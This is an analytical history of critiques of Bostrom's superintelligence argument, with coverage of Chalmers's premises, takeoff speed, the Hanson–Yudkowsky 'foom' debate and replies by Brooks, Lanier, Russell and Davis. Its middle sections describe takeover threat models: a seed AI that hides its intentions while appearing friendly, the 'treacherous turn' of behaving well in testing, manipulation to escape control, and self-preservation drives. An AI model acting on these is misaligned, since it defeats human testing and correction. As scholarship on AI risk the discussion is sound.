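# Early critiques of superintelligence arguments as chains of doubtful assumptions, 2014–2020

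## The argument the critics were answering

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known early statement of the case that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Over the next six years, technologists, cognitive scientists and science writers replied that the catastrophe he describes requires many doubtful assumptions to hold at once. Such an argument is conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any one of its premises is false. A disjunctive argument has several routes to its conclusion, so it can survive the loss of one. Whether Bostrom's argument is mostly conjunctive or mostly disjunctive depends on its steps and on how much confidence he placed in each.

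### Good's explosion and Chalmers's premises

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) places this passage near the start of his timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good explained how machines might overtake people in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

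Good's argument doesn't justify that "unquestionably", because a machine that can design a better machine might not do so, and even if it did, the improvements might be small and shrink with each generation. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he was not forecasting doom. He added the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, an article on Bostrom's book, prints the proviso in full, but many later quotations end just before it.

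One of those is in the most careful version of the argument before Bostrom's. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out to show opponents exactly what they would have to deny. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, used "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for systems beyond the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

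1. Before long, absent defeaters, AI will exist.
2. Soon after AI exists, absent defeaters, AI+ will exist.
3. Soon after AI+ exists, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Both terms are deliberately loose. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their existing capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers defined the term this narrowly because the conclusion would be nearly empty if a defeater could be anything that might prevent an explosion. A critic who thinks that improvement gets steadily harder is therefore denying premise 3, not pointing to a defeater.

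Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that engineers will eventually be able to emulate the brain, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, people should be able to as well. The second premise requires AI to come from a method that its makers can extend, such as a learning algorithm. Brain emulation does not meet this requirement, because a better copy of a brain is still only that brain. The third premise rests on what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He identified this as the crucial assumption and described how it could fail. If a 10% gain yields only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, these diminishing returns add up to a system about 21% better than the first, even over infinitely many generations. If every generation gains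 the full 10%, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times better. The argument depends on which case is closer to reality, and Chalmers claimed only "some plausibility" for constant 10% gains. As support, he pointed out that Turing could design much more than an average person, though their brains differ little.

He thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue. His numbered argument ends at the existence of AI++, and he discussed harm separately. He wrote that if a powerful system ever has the wrong values, "we can expect disaster". He did not think values had to be hostile to be wrong, and he doubted that humans would survive for long alongside a system that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence.

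The small institutes that worked on the danger wrote in a similar tone. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) said they were not predicting whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, because trying to influence the outcome would be pointless if it were already settled.

### Bostrom's steps

Bostrom joined the two halves, the explosion and the harm, and added an account of how a machine might come to control the world.

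Bostrom's first step is human-level AI, which he cautiously calls likely. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*, quotes him giving it "a fairly sizeable chance" by the middle of the century, with superintelligence following "perhaps fairly soon thereafter". Surveys of AI experts supported this view, and Ian Hogarth's *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* gives their figures as a 50% likelihood by 2040 and 90% by 2075. This part of the case is also disjunctive, since any of several routes could lead to superintelligence. Bostrom thought AI the most plausible, but he described four others: brain emulation, genetic enhancement, brain–machine interfaces, and networks of people and computers.

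Next comes the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom distinguished a slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, from a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of minutes to days. Later disputants mostly made do with two words, fast for days or months and slow for years or decades. To compare the cases he used a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

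Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In an example with invented numbers, human-level intelligence is 1, human researchers supply 1 unit of effort a year, and the formula gives the time the system takes to reach an intelligence of 100.

| Effort | Recalcitrance | Time from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers only, fixed at 1 | 10 | 990 years |
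| The system's own, equal to its intelligence | 10 | 46 years |
| The system's own | 1 | 4.6 years |
| The system's own | 0.01 | 17 days |
| The system's own | Rises with intelligence (10 times its level) | 990 years |

The second row differs from the first because the system has passed what Bostrom called the crossover, the point after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. Growth changes from linear to exponential. The last row also includes self-improvement, but growth there is no faster than in the first, because each gain in ability meets an equal gain in difficulty. The formula is true by definition, so it can classify possible takeoffs but can't show which one to expect. That requires evidence about recalcitrance.

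Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low at about the human level. Katja Grace (2014) lists them in *Superintelligence 6*, one of her weekly posts for an online reading group she led on the book. Researchers might find a single missing insight when everything else is ready. A machine that could read well might quickly absorb the content of the internet. Its owners could buy it far more hardware. Effort, meanwhile, would grow as success drew in money, and would grow faster after the crossover. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely and that a slow one could not be excluded.

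When Grace wrote this reasoning out in ten lines, she had to supply assumptions she could not find in the chapter, and she did not think the argument held. She gives no page number for the line saying that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence, and the second and fifth rows of the table differ on exactly this point. She also showed how far off the crossover might be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching, Google's own work speeds up by 0.05%, which is a feedback loop but too weak to call an explosion.

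Bostrom then argued that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one agent achieve complete world domination. Brundage's summary keeps the word "might", and this step is best read as a possibility that becomes more likely the faster the takeoff. Even sympathetic readers saw how much it depended on speed. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI alignment researcher, answered that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast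 change could bring a decisive advantage, but without such change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

How would the machine use its lead? Bostrom named six "superpowers", which Grace's *Superintelligence 8* sets out with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for raising its own abilities;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
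- hacking, for stealing hardware and money;
- technology research, for building weapons and surveillance;
- economic productivity, for earning the money that the rest would cost.

A system need not begin with all six superpowers, since skill at AI research might let it develop the others. But an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. It is hardly surprising that a machine with several such abilities could take over, so the open question is whether any machine would get that far ahead. Bostrom sketched a possible takeover in four phases. First, researchers build a seed AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an initial system designed to start recursive self-improvement. The seed AI then becomes the main contributor to its own improvement. Next, it prepares in secret while seeming friendly. Finally, it acts openly,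 perhaps beginning by killing its opponents.

Bostrom relied on two theses about goals to explain a machine's motives. In the orthogonality thesis, he asserted outright that "more or less" any level of intelligence can be combined with "more or less" any final goal. As Brundage put it, there is no contradiction in an agent as clever as Einstein having the final goal of counting the blades of grass in a yard. The thesis is weaker than many of its critics and some of its supporters have supposed, because it concerns only which minds are possible. It does not by itself imply anything about which minds engineers will build.

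The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. A 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro anticipated it. Bostrom listed the means as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and resources. He thought, again with caveats, that a wide variety of agents would likely seek them. His standard illustration is a superintelligence whose final goal is to make paperclips. It has no malice toward people, but it could make more paperclips with more matter and energy, people are made of matter, and they might try to switch it off. Limiting the number of paperclips does not obviously help. In a variant that Hogarth recounts, the machine is told to make exactly a thousand. It makes them, considers that it may have miscounted, and takes over the resources of the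 known universe to keep checking.

Bostrom described the treacherous turn as a problem for the obvious safeguard of testing a system while it is still weak and releasing it only if it behaves well. A system with harmful goals, if it is clever enough to understand its position, has reason to cooperate while people can stop it and to strike once they no longer can. Safe and unsafe systems would then both behave well in testing, so good behaviour would not be evidence of safety. For this argument, Bostrom needed to show only that a treacherous turn could happen, not that it would.

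The conclusion is also hedged. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes an intelligence explosion as "a serious possibility" and existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" of one. In the map, the case for the first claim is disjunctive, since alternative technological paths could lead to superintelligence. The case for the second is conjunctive, since it needs superpowers, orthogonality and instrumental convergence together. How to turn these hedges into a single probability later became a separate dispute.

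### Four premises under dispute

Critics would return to four premises more than to any others, and the four do quite different work.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved ones do this better, is part of the argument's takeoff step. Doubts about it are older than the book. If it fails, or if rising difficulty cancels it out, the argument loses its case for a fast takeoff and most of the reason to expect one project to leave all others behind. Superintelligence might still arrive more slowly, and the two theses about goals don't depend on how long it takes.

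The claim that intelligence has no near limit is separate from any claim about how fast it grows, because a low limit would stop slow growth as well as fast growth. Bostrom supported it partly by pointing to the "enormous" advantages of machines in hardware and software, including the ease of copying them and adding memory. Following Yudkowsky, he also suggested that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is probably small compared with the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence. Chalmers had argued that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to an upper bound. This seems right, but there could be room above the human level without there being enough for a machine to overpower a civilization, which a takeover would require.

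The premise that an agent's goals stay fixed comes from instrumental convergence. An agent that wants paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer if its goal changed, so it has reason to protect that goal. Critics would ask why such an intelligent agent would never reconsider a stupid goal. Goals that change are not safe either, though this is less often noticed. Chalmers feared that engineers might give the first system good values and that its successors would lose them.

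Finally, easy takeover combines several of Bostrom's steps, because the AI would need the lead, the superpowers and enough concealment to get past the people watching it. Bostrom claimed less here than critics often assumed, calling takeover possible and giving a story to show how it could happen.

### Musk, Hawking and Gates

Long, heavily qualified books by academic philosophers rarely provoke newspaper columns, but Bostrom's had famous readers. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014, and that October he compared work on AI to summoning a demon. Bill Gates also endorsed it, and said in January 2015 that he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The press grouped him with Musk and Gates, although he was not reviewing Bostrom's book. Musk also gave $10 million for AI safety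 research, and Brundage notes that $1.5 million of it was to go to a centre that Bostrom led.

The public therefore met the argument mainly as a few alarming sentences from celebrities, without the formula or the "might". Many of the first critics were replying to those sentences. Brundage complained in 2015 that op-eds kept citing the limits of present-day AI against a book that allowed that superintelligence might be decades away and argued that the safety work would need that time. The pieces he cites include a Business Insider article offering "7 Reasons Elon Musk Is Wrong" and a Popular Science article headlined "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better".

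## Doubts about self-improvement before 2014

Most of the objections to a fast takeoff were already in print when Bostrom's book appeared. Critics were usually answering either Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who forecast a technological "singularity" for 2045, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Kurzweil extrapolated from the acceleration of technology in general, with computer chips as his main example. Yudkowsky argued for an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. An objection that refutes one forecast may not refute the other, and critics did not always make clear which one they meant.

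### Hawkins on limits

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked well-known technologists and scientists about the singularity. The special report contains more attitudes than arguments. Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel, called himself a skeptic but said he didn't know why he felt that way. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who would return to the subject after Bostrom's book, replied that being able to imagine a future isn't evidence that it will happen, and cited the domed cities and jet packs people imagined when he was a child. He was taking an outside view, judging the forecast by the record of similar forecasts rather than by the reasoning behind it.

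Jeff Hawkins gave reasons for his doubts about self-improvement. He had founded Palm, which made handheld computers, and then Numenta, which was developing a computer memory system based on the human neocortex. He asked people to imagine a computer that could design computers faster than itself. Progress might speed up, he argued, but there are limits to how big computers can get and how fast they can run, so in the end "we'd just get there a bit faster". Exponential growth also uses up matter, energy and time exponentially, and he saw no reason why intelligent machines should be exempt. He also thought that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, so a better-designed machine would still have a lot to learn.

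Hawkins was surely right that there is a ceiling, but this tells us little unless someone can say where it is. He expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly. If the ceiling is far above human ability, getting there a bit faster could matter a great deal to anyone trying to prepare. His point about training is a stronger objection to a takeoff lasting days, since some experience comes only at the speed of the outside world. The objection is weaker once one machine has been trained, because engineers can copy what it learned into many others.

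The same report treated "the idea of a conscious machine" as central to every version of the singularity, and two of its articles were about consciousness. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing in defence of the intelligence explosion, set aside objections based on consciousness. They argued that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, and that chess programs already pursue a goal without being conscious. This reply does not answer Hawkins's objection, which concerns what machines can do.

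### Hanson's economy of small innovations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that any single project could race ahead of the rest of the world. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts. The exchange became known as the "foom" debate, after Yudkowsky's word for a sudden local takeoff. MIRI later collected the posts in an ebook, along with a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

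Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected life to change greatly. Haggstrom (2013), describing the ebook on his blog, explains that Hanson expected engineers to learn to emulate human brains in software. People could then copy minds cheaply, which would quickly transform the labour market and the economy. Hanson forecast that the world economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year, instead of the decades it takes today. Yudkowsky gave more weight to a scenario in which an AI designs a smarter AI, and so on, until within weeks or even hours one system can take over the world.

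In an early post in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson framed his doubt as an investment decision. He imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and use them only to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools improve one another all the time, and the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history had been big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

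Hanson thought that progress consists mostly of many small innovations, spread over an economy whose members buy from, copy and hire one another. An AI project would then depend on outsiders for most of what it needs, and its discoveries would soon leak to rivals. Even a system that was very good at AI research would contribute only a small part of total progress.

Hanson's argument against expecting a single winner is a good one. Nobody in 2014 could name a company that had done what UberTool proposes, and Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage requires a project to do something very similar. But Hanson's evidence comes from a world in which every innovator had a human brain, and his own three exceptions show that growth rates can jump. Much of the danger would also remain even if he were right, because an economy that was run by fast, cheap artificial minds and doubled every few months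 could go badly for humans without any single project controlling it.

### The complexity brake

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an MIT Technology Review article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves, disputed Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Kurzweil had claimed that the twenty-first century would see the equivalent of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of around 2000. Allen and Greaves answered that faster chips are not enough, because human-level AI also needs software. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, summarized the article in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). The summary lists the sources they considered for that software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch.

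Allen and Greaves thought that a "complexity brake" would slow the science even if chips kept improving. They argued that as researchers go deeper into a natural system, each further step takes more specialised knowledge and their theories have to become more complicated. Their main example was neuroscience. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

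The obvious reply is that engineers may not need to understand the brain. One commenter on the LessWrong thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* complained that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence. Allen had said that brittle AI programs could not, for example, infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. The commenter suspected that once a program could do that, human-level AI would not be far off. The commenter also reported that Hanson had found faults in Allen's reasoning, so the doubters didn't all agree. Chalmers's point about blind evolution supports the idea that AI could be built from scratch, but it doesn't show that this would be quick.

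The complexity brake is an argument against human-level AI arriving by a certain date. Until such a system exists, human researchers have to do the work and acquire the specialised knowledge it requires. Allen and Greaves claimed no more than this, and allowed that a singularity "might one day occur". To use the brake against an intelligence explosion, one must also claim that the work gets harder faster than AI systems get better at it. Allen and Greaves had evidence that brain science was becoming harder, but no comparison with what a machine researcher could do.

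### Yudkowsky's question about returns

Yudkowsky (2013) examines that comparison in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks how much an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve its own thinking, whether through more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and calls this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment. His question is a quantitative version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

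Yudkowsky introduced the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, while insisting that he was not arguing by analogy. Physicists use *k* for the average number of neutrons produced by the fissions that one neutron causes. When *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. The Chicago reactor reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the same *k* had been reached without the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on how soon the returns arrive as well as on how large they are. An AI that can rewrite its software or rent more servers gets its returns sooner than one that must wait for a new chip factory.

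He then described three possible outcomes:

| Return on cognitive reinvestment | His name for it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Improvements die out, and life continues mostly as before |
| *k* slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy |
| Prompt *k* well above 1 | Intelligence explosion | One system improves itself far faster than people can react |

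The prediction that self-improvement will fizzle out rests on an argument from computer science that most interesting problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. If an AI invests *w* units of work in itself, it gets back only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithm is to base 10, the first round returns 3 units. The AI adds these to its investment, and the next round returns 3.0013. After that the gains are too small to notice.

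The combustion scenario is roughly Hanson's, although Yudkowsky noted that Hanson had not confirmed it as a fair account. World growth has been roughly exponential for decades, which suggests a *k* slightly above 1, and any one AI would contribute little compared with an economy of seven billion people. Yudkowsky objected that this record comes from people whose discoveries did not let them enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Economists call this kind of objection the Lucas critique, which holds that a regularity observed under one set of conditions may fail when the conditions change. Yudkowsky also answered Hanson's point about leaks. Countries that fall behind can catch up because knowledge crosses borders, but chimpanzees never caught up with our ancestors because hominid genetic innovations did not reach the chimpanzee gene pool. Which comparison fits AI better depends on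 how easily rivals can copy an improvement, which neither man could know in 2013.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI, as a rational agent, would look for ways around obstacles, unlike uranium, which cannot push a control rod back out. This is reasonable, but there may be no way around a given bottleneck. He was more convincing against attempts to rule out self-improvement by definition. One such definition required an isolated program to increase its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce it, which can grow only as the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine doesn't need this kind of growth to invent powerful technologies.

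Yudkowsky's own explosion scenario is much more open to doubt. The AI buys or steals computing power, works out how to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make the molecules, and uses those to build molecular nanotechnology. He admitted that every such story "will import large numbers of auxiliary assumptions". Showing that the nanotechnology is implausible would undermine this particular scenario, but wouldn't show that the returns on reinvestment are low. He wanted people to discuss those returns separately from other questions, such as whether governments would intervene. Otherwise, he complained, one person says that monitoring will prevent an explosion, another says that monitoring doesn't matter because an explosion is impossible, and nobody examines either claim.

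### The evidence from hominids and chess

Yudkowsky drew his evidence against a fizzle mainly from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence required exponentially more effort, the later steps should have taken vastly longer than the earlier ones, but going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though he thought a more careful one led to roughly the same conclusion.

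Brain size is harder to interpret. Human brains are more than three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but when Yudkowsky announced the report on LessWrong, he warned against dividing the difference in ability by the difference in size. A larger brain needs more energy, so selection favours growth only while the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. Hominid brains kept growing, which suggests that extra tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the wiring was improving. This growth doesn't show how much more intelligence a brain gains from being larger.

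The fossils show that intelligence did not become sharply harder to improve on the way up to the human level. But no hominid used its intelligence to redesign its children's brains, so this is not a case of reinvestment. Yudkowsky argued that if natural selection could produce steady gains without reinvestment, a system that does reinvest should do better. This follows only if the next improvements are not much harder than the last ones, and evolution provides no evidence about difficulty above the human level. Some of the human advantage may also come from language and accumulated knowledge rather than from better brains.

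The returns to computing power are easier to measure in chess. With a fixed program, each multiplication of computing power adds about the same number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Measured in points, the returns seem to diminish, as in the fizzle. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. At any level of play, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one, so equal steps in rating multiply a player's advantage. Whether the returns diminish therefore depends on which measure matters, and there was no comparable scale for skill at inventing things or running a company.

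Better software improved chess programs with less computing power than better hardware required. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a later program called Deep Rybka 3. He rated Deep Blue at about 2,700 points on 11.8 billion operations per second and Deep Rybka 3 at 3,202 on 2.4 billion, a gain of some 500 points on about a fifth of the computing power. The comparison overstates the software's contribution because it leaves out the work of Deep Blue's hundreds of special-purpose chess chips. Even so, the gain from algorithms was large, but it came entirely from human programmers, and no chess program had designed its successor.

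### What neither side could measure

Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understood cognitive algorithms well enough to calculate the returns on self-improvement the way Enrico Fermi had calculated when his reactor would become self-sustaining. He also thought it was probably impossible to know when an intelligence explosion would occur. He proposed that each side write down its curve for the returns and state which historical observations would prove that curve wrong. MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013) presented the report as an exposition of an open problem.

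By 2014, nobody had shown convincingly whether AI research would get harder faster than AI improved. The critics had good reasons to doubt Kurzweil's date and the idea that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. But Yudkowsky had shown that they could not just assume the difficulty of research would grow faster than AI's abilities. His evidence is enough to treat a fast takeoff as a serious possibility and to justify studying the danger, but not to support Bostrom's stronger judgment that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. That judgment depends on how hard it is to improve AI beyond the human level, and hominids and chess programs are weak evidence about that. Yudkowsky hoped that economists would take up the problem. Growth equations for it and measurements of the returns to AI research came later.

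## The first replies to Bostrom's book, 2014–2016: motives, distance and expert opinion

Computer scientists and philosophers began responding to Bostrom in autumn 2014. Few of them discussed the takeoff, which earlier critics had focused on. Most argued that machines have no motives of their own, or that human-level AI is too far away to worry about.

### Lanier and Brooks on machines without motives

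The computer scientist and writer Jaron Lanier argued in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk published by the online magazine Edge, that belief in AI does more harm than AI itself. He thought that technologists had recreated a religion in which a supreme being will run the world once a coming threshold is crossed. He gave automatic translation as an example of the harm. Translation programs match new documents against examples from millions of human translators, and companies collect fresh examples every day without paying for them. Lanier argued that calling the result an artificial mind hides the translators' contribution.

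This doesn't contradict Bostrom, because companies could underpay translators now and lose control of a machine later. Lanier came closer to disagreeing with him when he imagined cheap assassination drones that anyone could make on a 3-D printer. He thought it hardly mattered whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program sent them out to kill people, because the harm comes from the actuator, the device that acts on the physical world. He concluded that society should control dangerous actuators and stop worrying about algorithms.

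Lanier was in effect denying that superior intelligence would make takeover easy. His advice about drones is sensible, but he made the two scenarios equal by assuming that the AI does the same thing as the teenagers. Bostrom's AI could hack, persuade and invent, so it might find actuators nobody had thought to guard. Lanier was still arguing in 2023 that humanity had nothing to fear, according to Semafor's notice of his interview on the Al Jazeera programme *The Bottom Line*.

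Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told readers to relax in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014). He thought a malevolent AI would need an intention to do harm, a deep understanding of people, and hands or tools good enough to outmanoeuvre them. Deep learning could sort pictures of cats, he argued, but it gave a machine no goals and no idea what a cat is. He suggested that the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot, because it circles a dirty patch until it no longer detects dirt in its suction system. Yet it doesn't know that humans or houses exist. Brooks wrote that, with spectacular luck, thirty years of work would produce AI with the intentions of a lizard, and that malevolent AI would most likely take centuries.

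The point about intention is an objection to fears of malicious AI, but Bostrom's paperclip maker isn't malicious. The point about distance does contradict Bostrom's claim that human-level AI has a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century. Brooks noted that people had built aeroplanes for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch like a bird, and that this took new mathematics as well as faster computers. He also cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. It found that experts had done no better than anyone else, and that forecasters tended to say human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year.

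That record is as good a reason to distrust anyone who says human-level AI is centuries away as it is to distrust anyone who promises it in twenty years. In the LessWrong discussion *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one commenter agreed with most of what Brooks wrote but would not rule out a breakthrough within 25 years, which seems to me about as strong a conclusion as the evidence allowed.

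### Searle and Bishop on understanding

The 2014 blog post *Is AI a Myth*, from Utopia or Dystopia, grouped Lanier with the philosopher John Searle, who had written on the subject in the New York Review of Books that October. In Searle's famous Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and manipulates Chinese symbols by following a program by hand. His replies read like those of a fluent speaker, though he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either.

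Searle accepted that the replies in his Chinese room story are good but denied that there is any understanding behind them. Bostrom's argument depends only on how well a system performs, so Muehlhauser and Salamon's answer to the objection about consciousness applies here too.

Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, repeated Searle's Chinese room argument and added two more in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He calls the first "Dancing with Pixies". He argued that, over a limited period, one can map the steps of any program's run onto the changing states of any physical object. If running the program made a robot conscious, a cup of tea would be conscious too. Bishop found this absurd and so rejected machine consciousness. Like Searle's argument, this one puts no limit on what a machine can do.

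The other argument starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. The physicist Roger Penrose claimed that human mathematicians can see that these statements are true, and inferred that this insight isn't computation. If he is right, no program can match the whole human mind, and Chalmers's route to AI through brain emulation fails. But mathematicians can see that the statements are true only if they know that the system is consistent, and it is far from clear that they could know this about something as complicated as their own reasoning. Bishop acknowledged that critics had attacked the argument extensively. Even without such insight, a machine might still be very good at hacking.

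Bishop concluded that a person working with an AI would always be more powerful than that AI alone. Tony Prescott, a cognitive neuroscientist at Sheffield, had used the same idea in *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind* to argue that an AI could not easily take over. He said a hostile AI would have to outwit humans together with their loyal AI systems, and cited the success of human-computer teams in chess. He was right that people would have machines on their side, but a team keeps its advantage only while the human contributes something. Prescott also took for granted that the other systems would be loyal. If Bostrom's treacherous turn is possible, their good behaviour wouldn't prove their loyalty.

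Bishop still saw an existential threat in "Artificial Stupidity", meaning poorly designed systems that react to one another without human supervision. This threat does not depend on superintelligence or on any of the four disputed premises. In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon had raised the price of an out-of-print book about flies to $23,698,655.93, and Bishop feared that armed robots might escalate a border incident in the same way. South Korea had already put machine-gun robots on its border with the North, although people operated them remotely.

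### Russell's case without malice

Lanier's talk drew replies on Edge from scientists and writers, including Steven Pinker, whose views on machine motives were part of a later dispute. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, complained that many of the others were answering bad arguments about consciousness and evil intent while ignoring Omohundro and Bostrom. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces the main part of his comment. His concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

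Russell used "quality" to mean how well a system's actions can be expected to achieve the objective its designer specified. That objective may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. Like Omohundro and Bostrom, he expected a sufficiently capable system to seek survival and resources.

Russell stated the danger mathematically. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*, it will often push the rest to extreme values, even if people care about them. For example, a program might divide $10 million between making goods and cleaning a factory's waste water, with an objective that counts only the goods. Every dollar spent on cleaning lowers its score, so it spends nothing on cleaning. A more capable program would find this solution more reliably. In another piece for Edge, Russell distinguished being better at making decisions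 from making better decisions.

Russell's argument answers the objection about motives well. Bishop had written that any apparent goal in a robot merely reflects its designer's wishes, and Russell's argument requires only that the designer state those wishes badly. It also doesn't include recursive self-improvement or a fast takeoff. But Russell assumed that engineers would build powerful systems that pursue a fixed objective across much of the world. Brooks's Roomba doesn't do this, and the argument doesn't show that its successors would.

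Russell also answered Brooks's estimate of centuries with a story from nuclear physics. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story again in slides published by MIRI. It shows how quickly a confident expert can turn out to be wrong, but experts have also been right to call many things remote. Szilard did not demonstrate the necessary reaction in uranium until March 1939.

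In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem was too remote to work on, and he did not deny any premise of Bostrom's argument. His view is reasonable if people will see the danger coming and have time to respond. Mars would presumably fill up slowly and in plain sight, but Bostrom feared a short takeoff by a machine that hid its intentions. Ng's comparison therefore works only if Bostrom is wrong about both the speed and the concealment. There was still a case for waiting, because nobody in 2015 knew how a human-level system would work, and research done that early might have turned out to be useless.

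### Davis on power and morals, with Bensinger's replies

The most thorough reply came from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) called Bostrom's opening chapters the best survey he had seen of the paths to superhuman intelligence, but found serious flaws in most of the rest of the book. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the review in 2015, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered it that February in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*.

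Davis first objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity with almost no upper limit. Bostrom had called this a simplification, but Davis thought the prediction of a quick passage to superintelligence depended on it. He accepted that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a man and a mouse, but he didn't think it followed that engineers would cross the smaller gap quickly. Scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares, because people like Einstein are rare.

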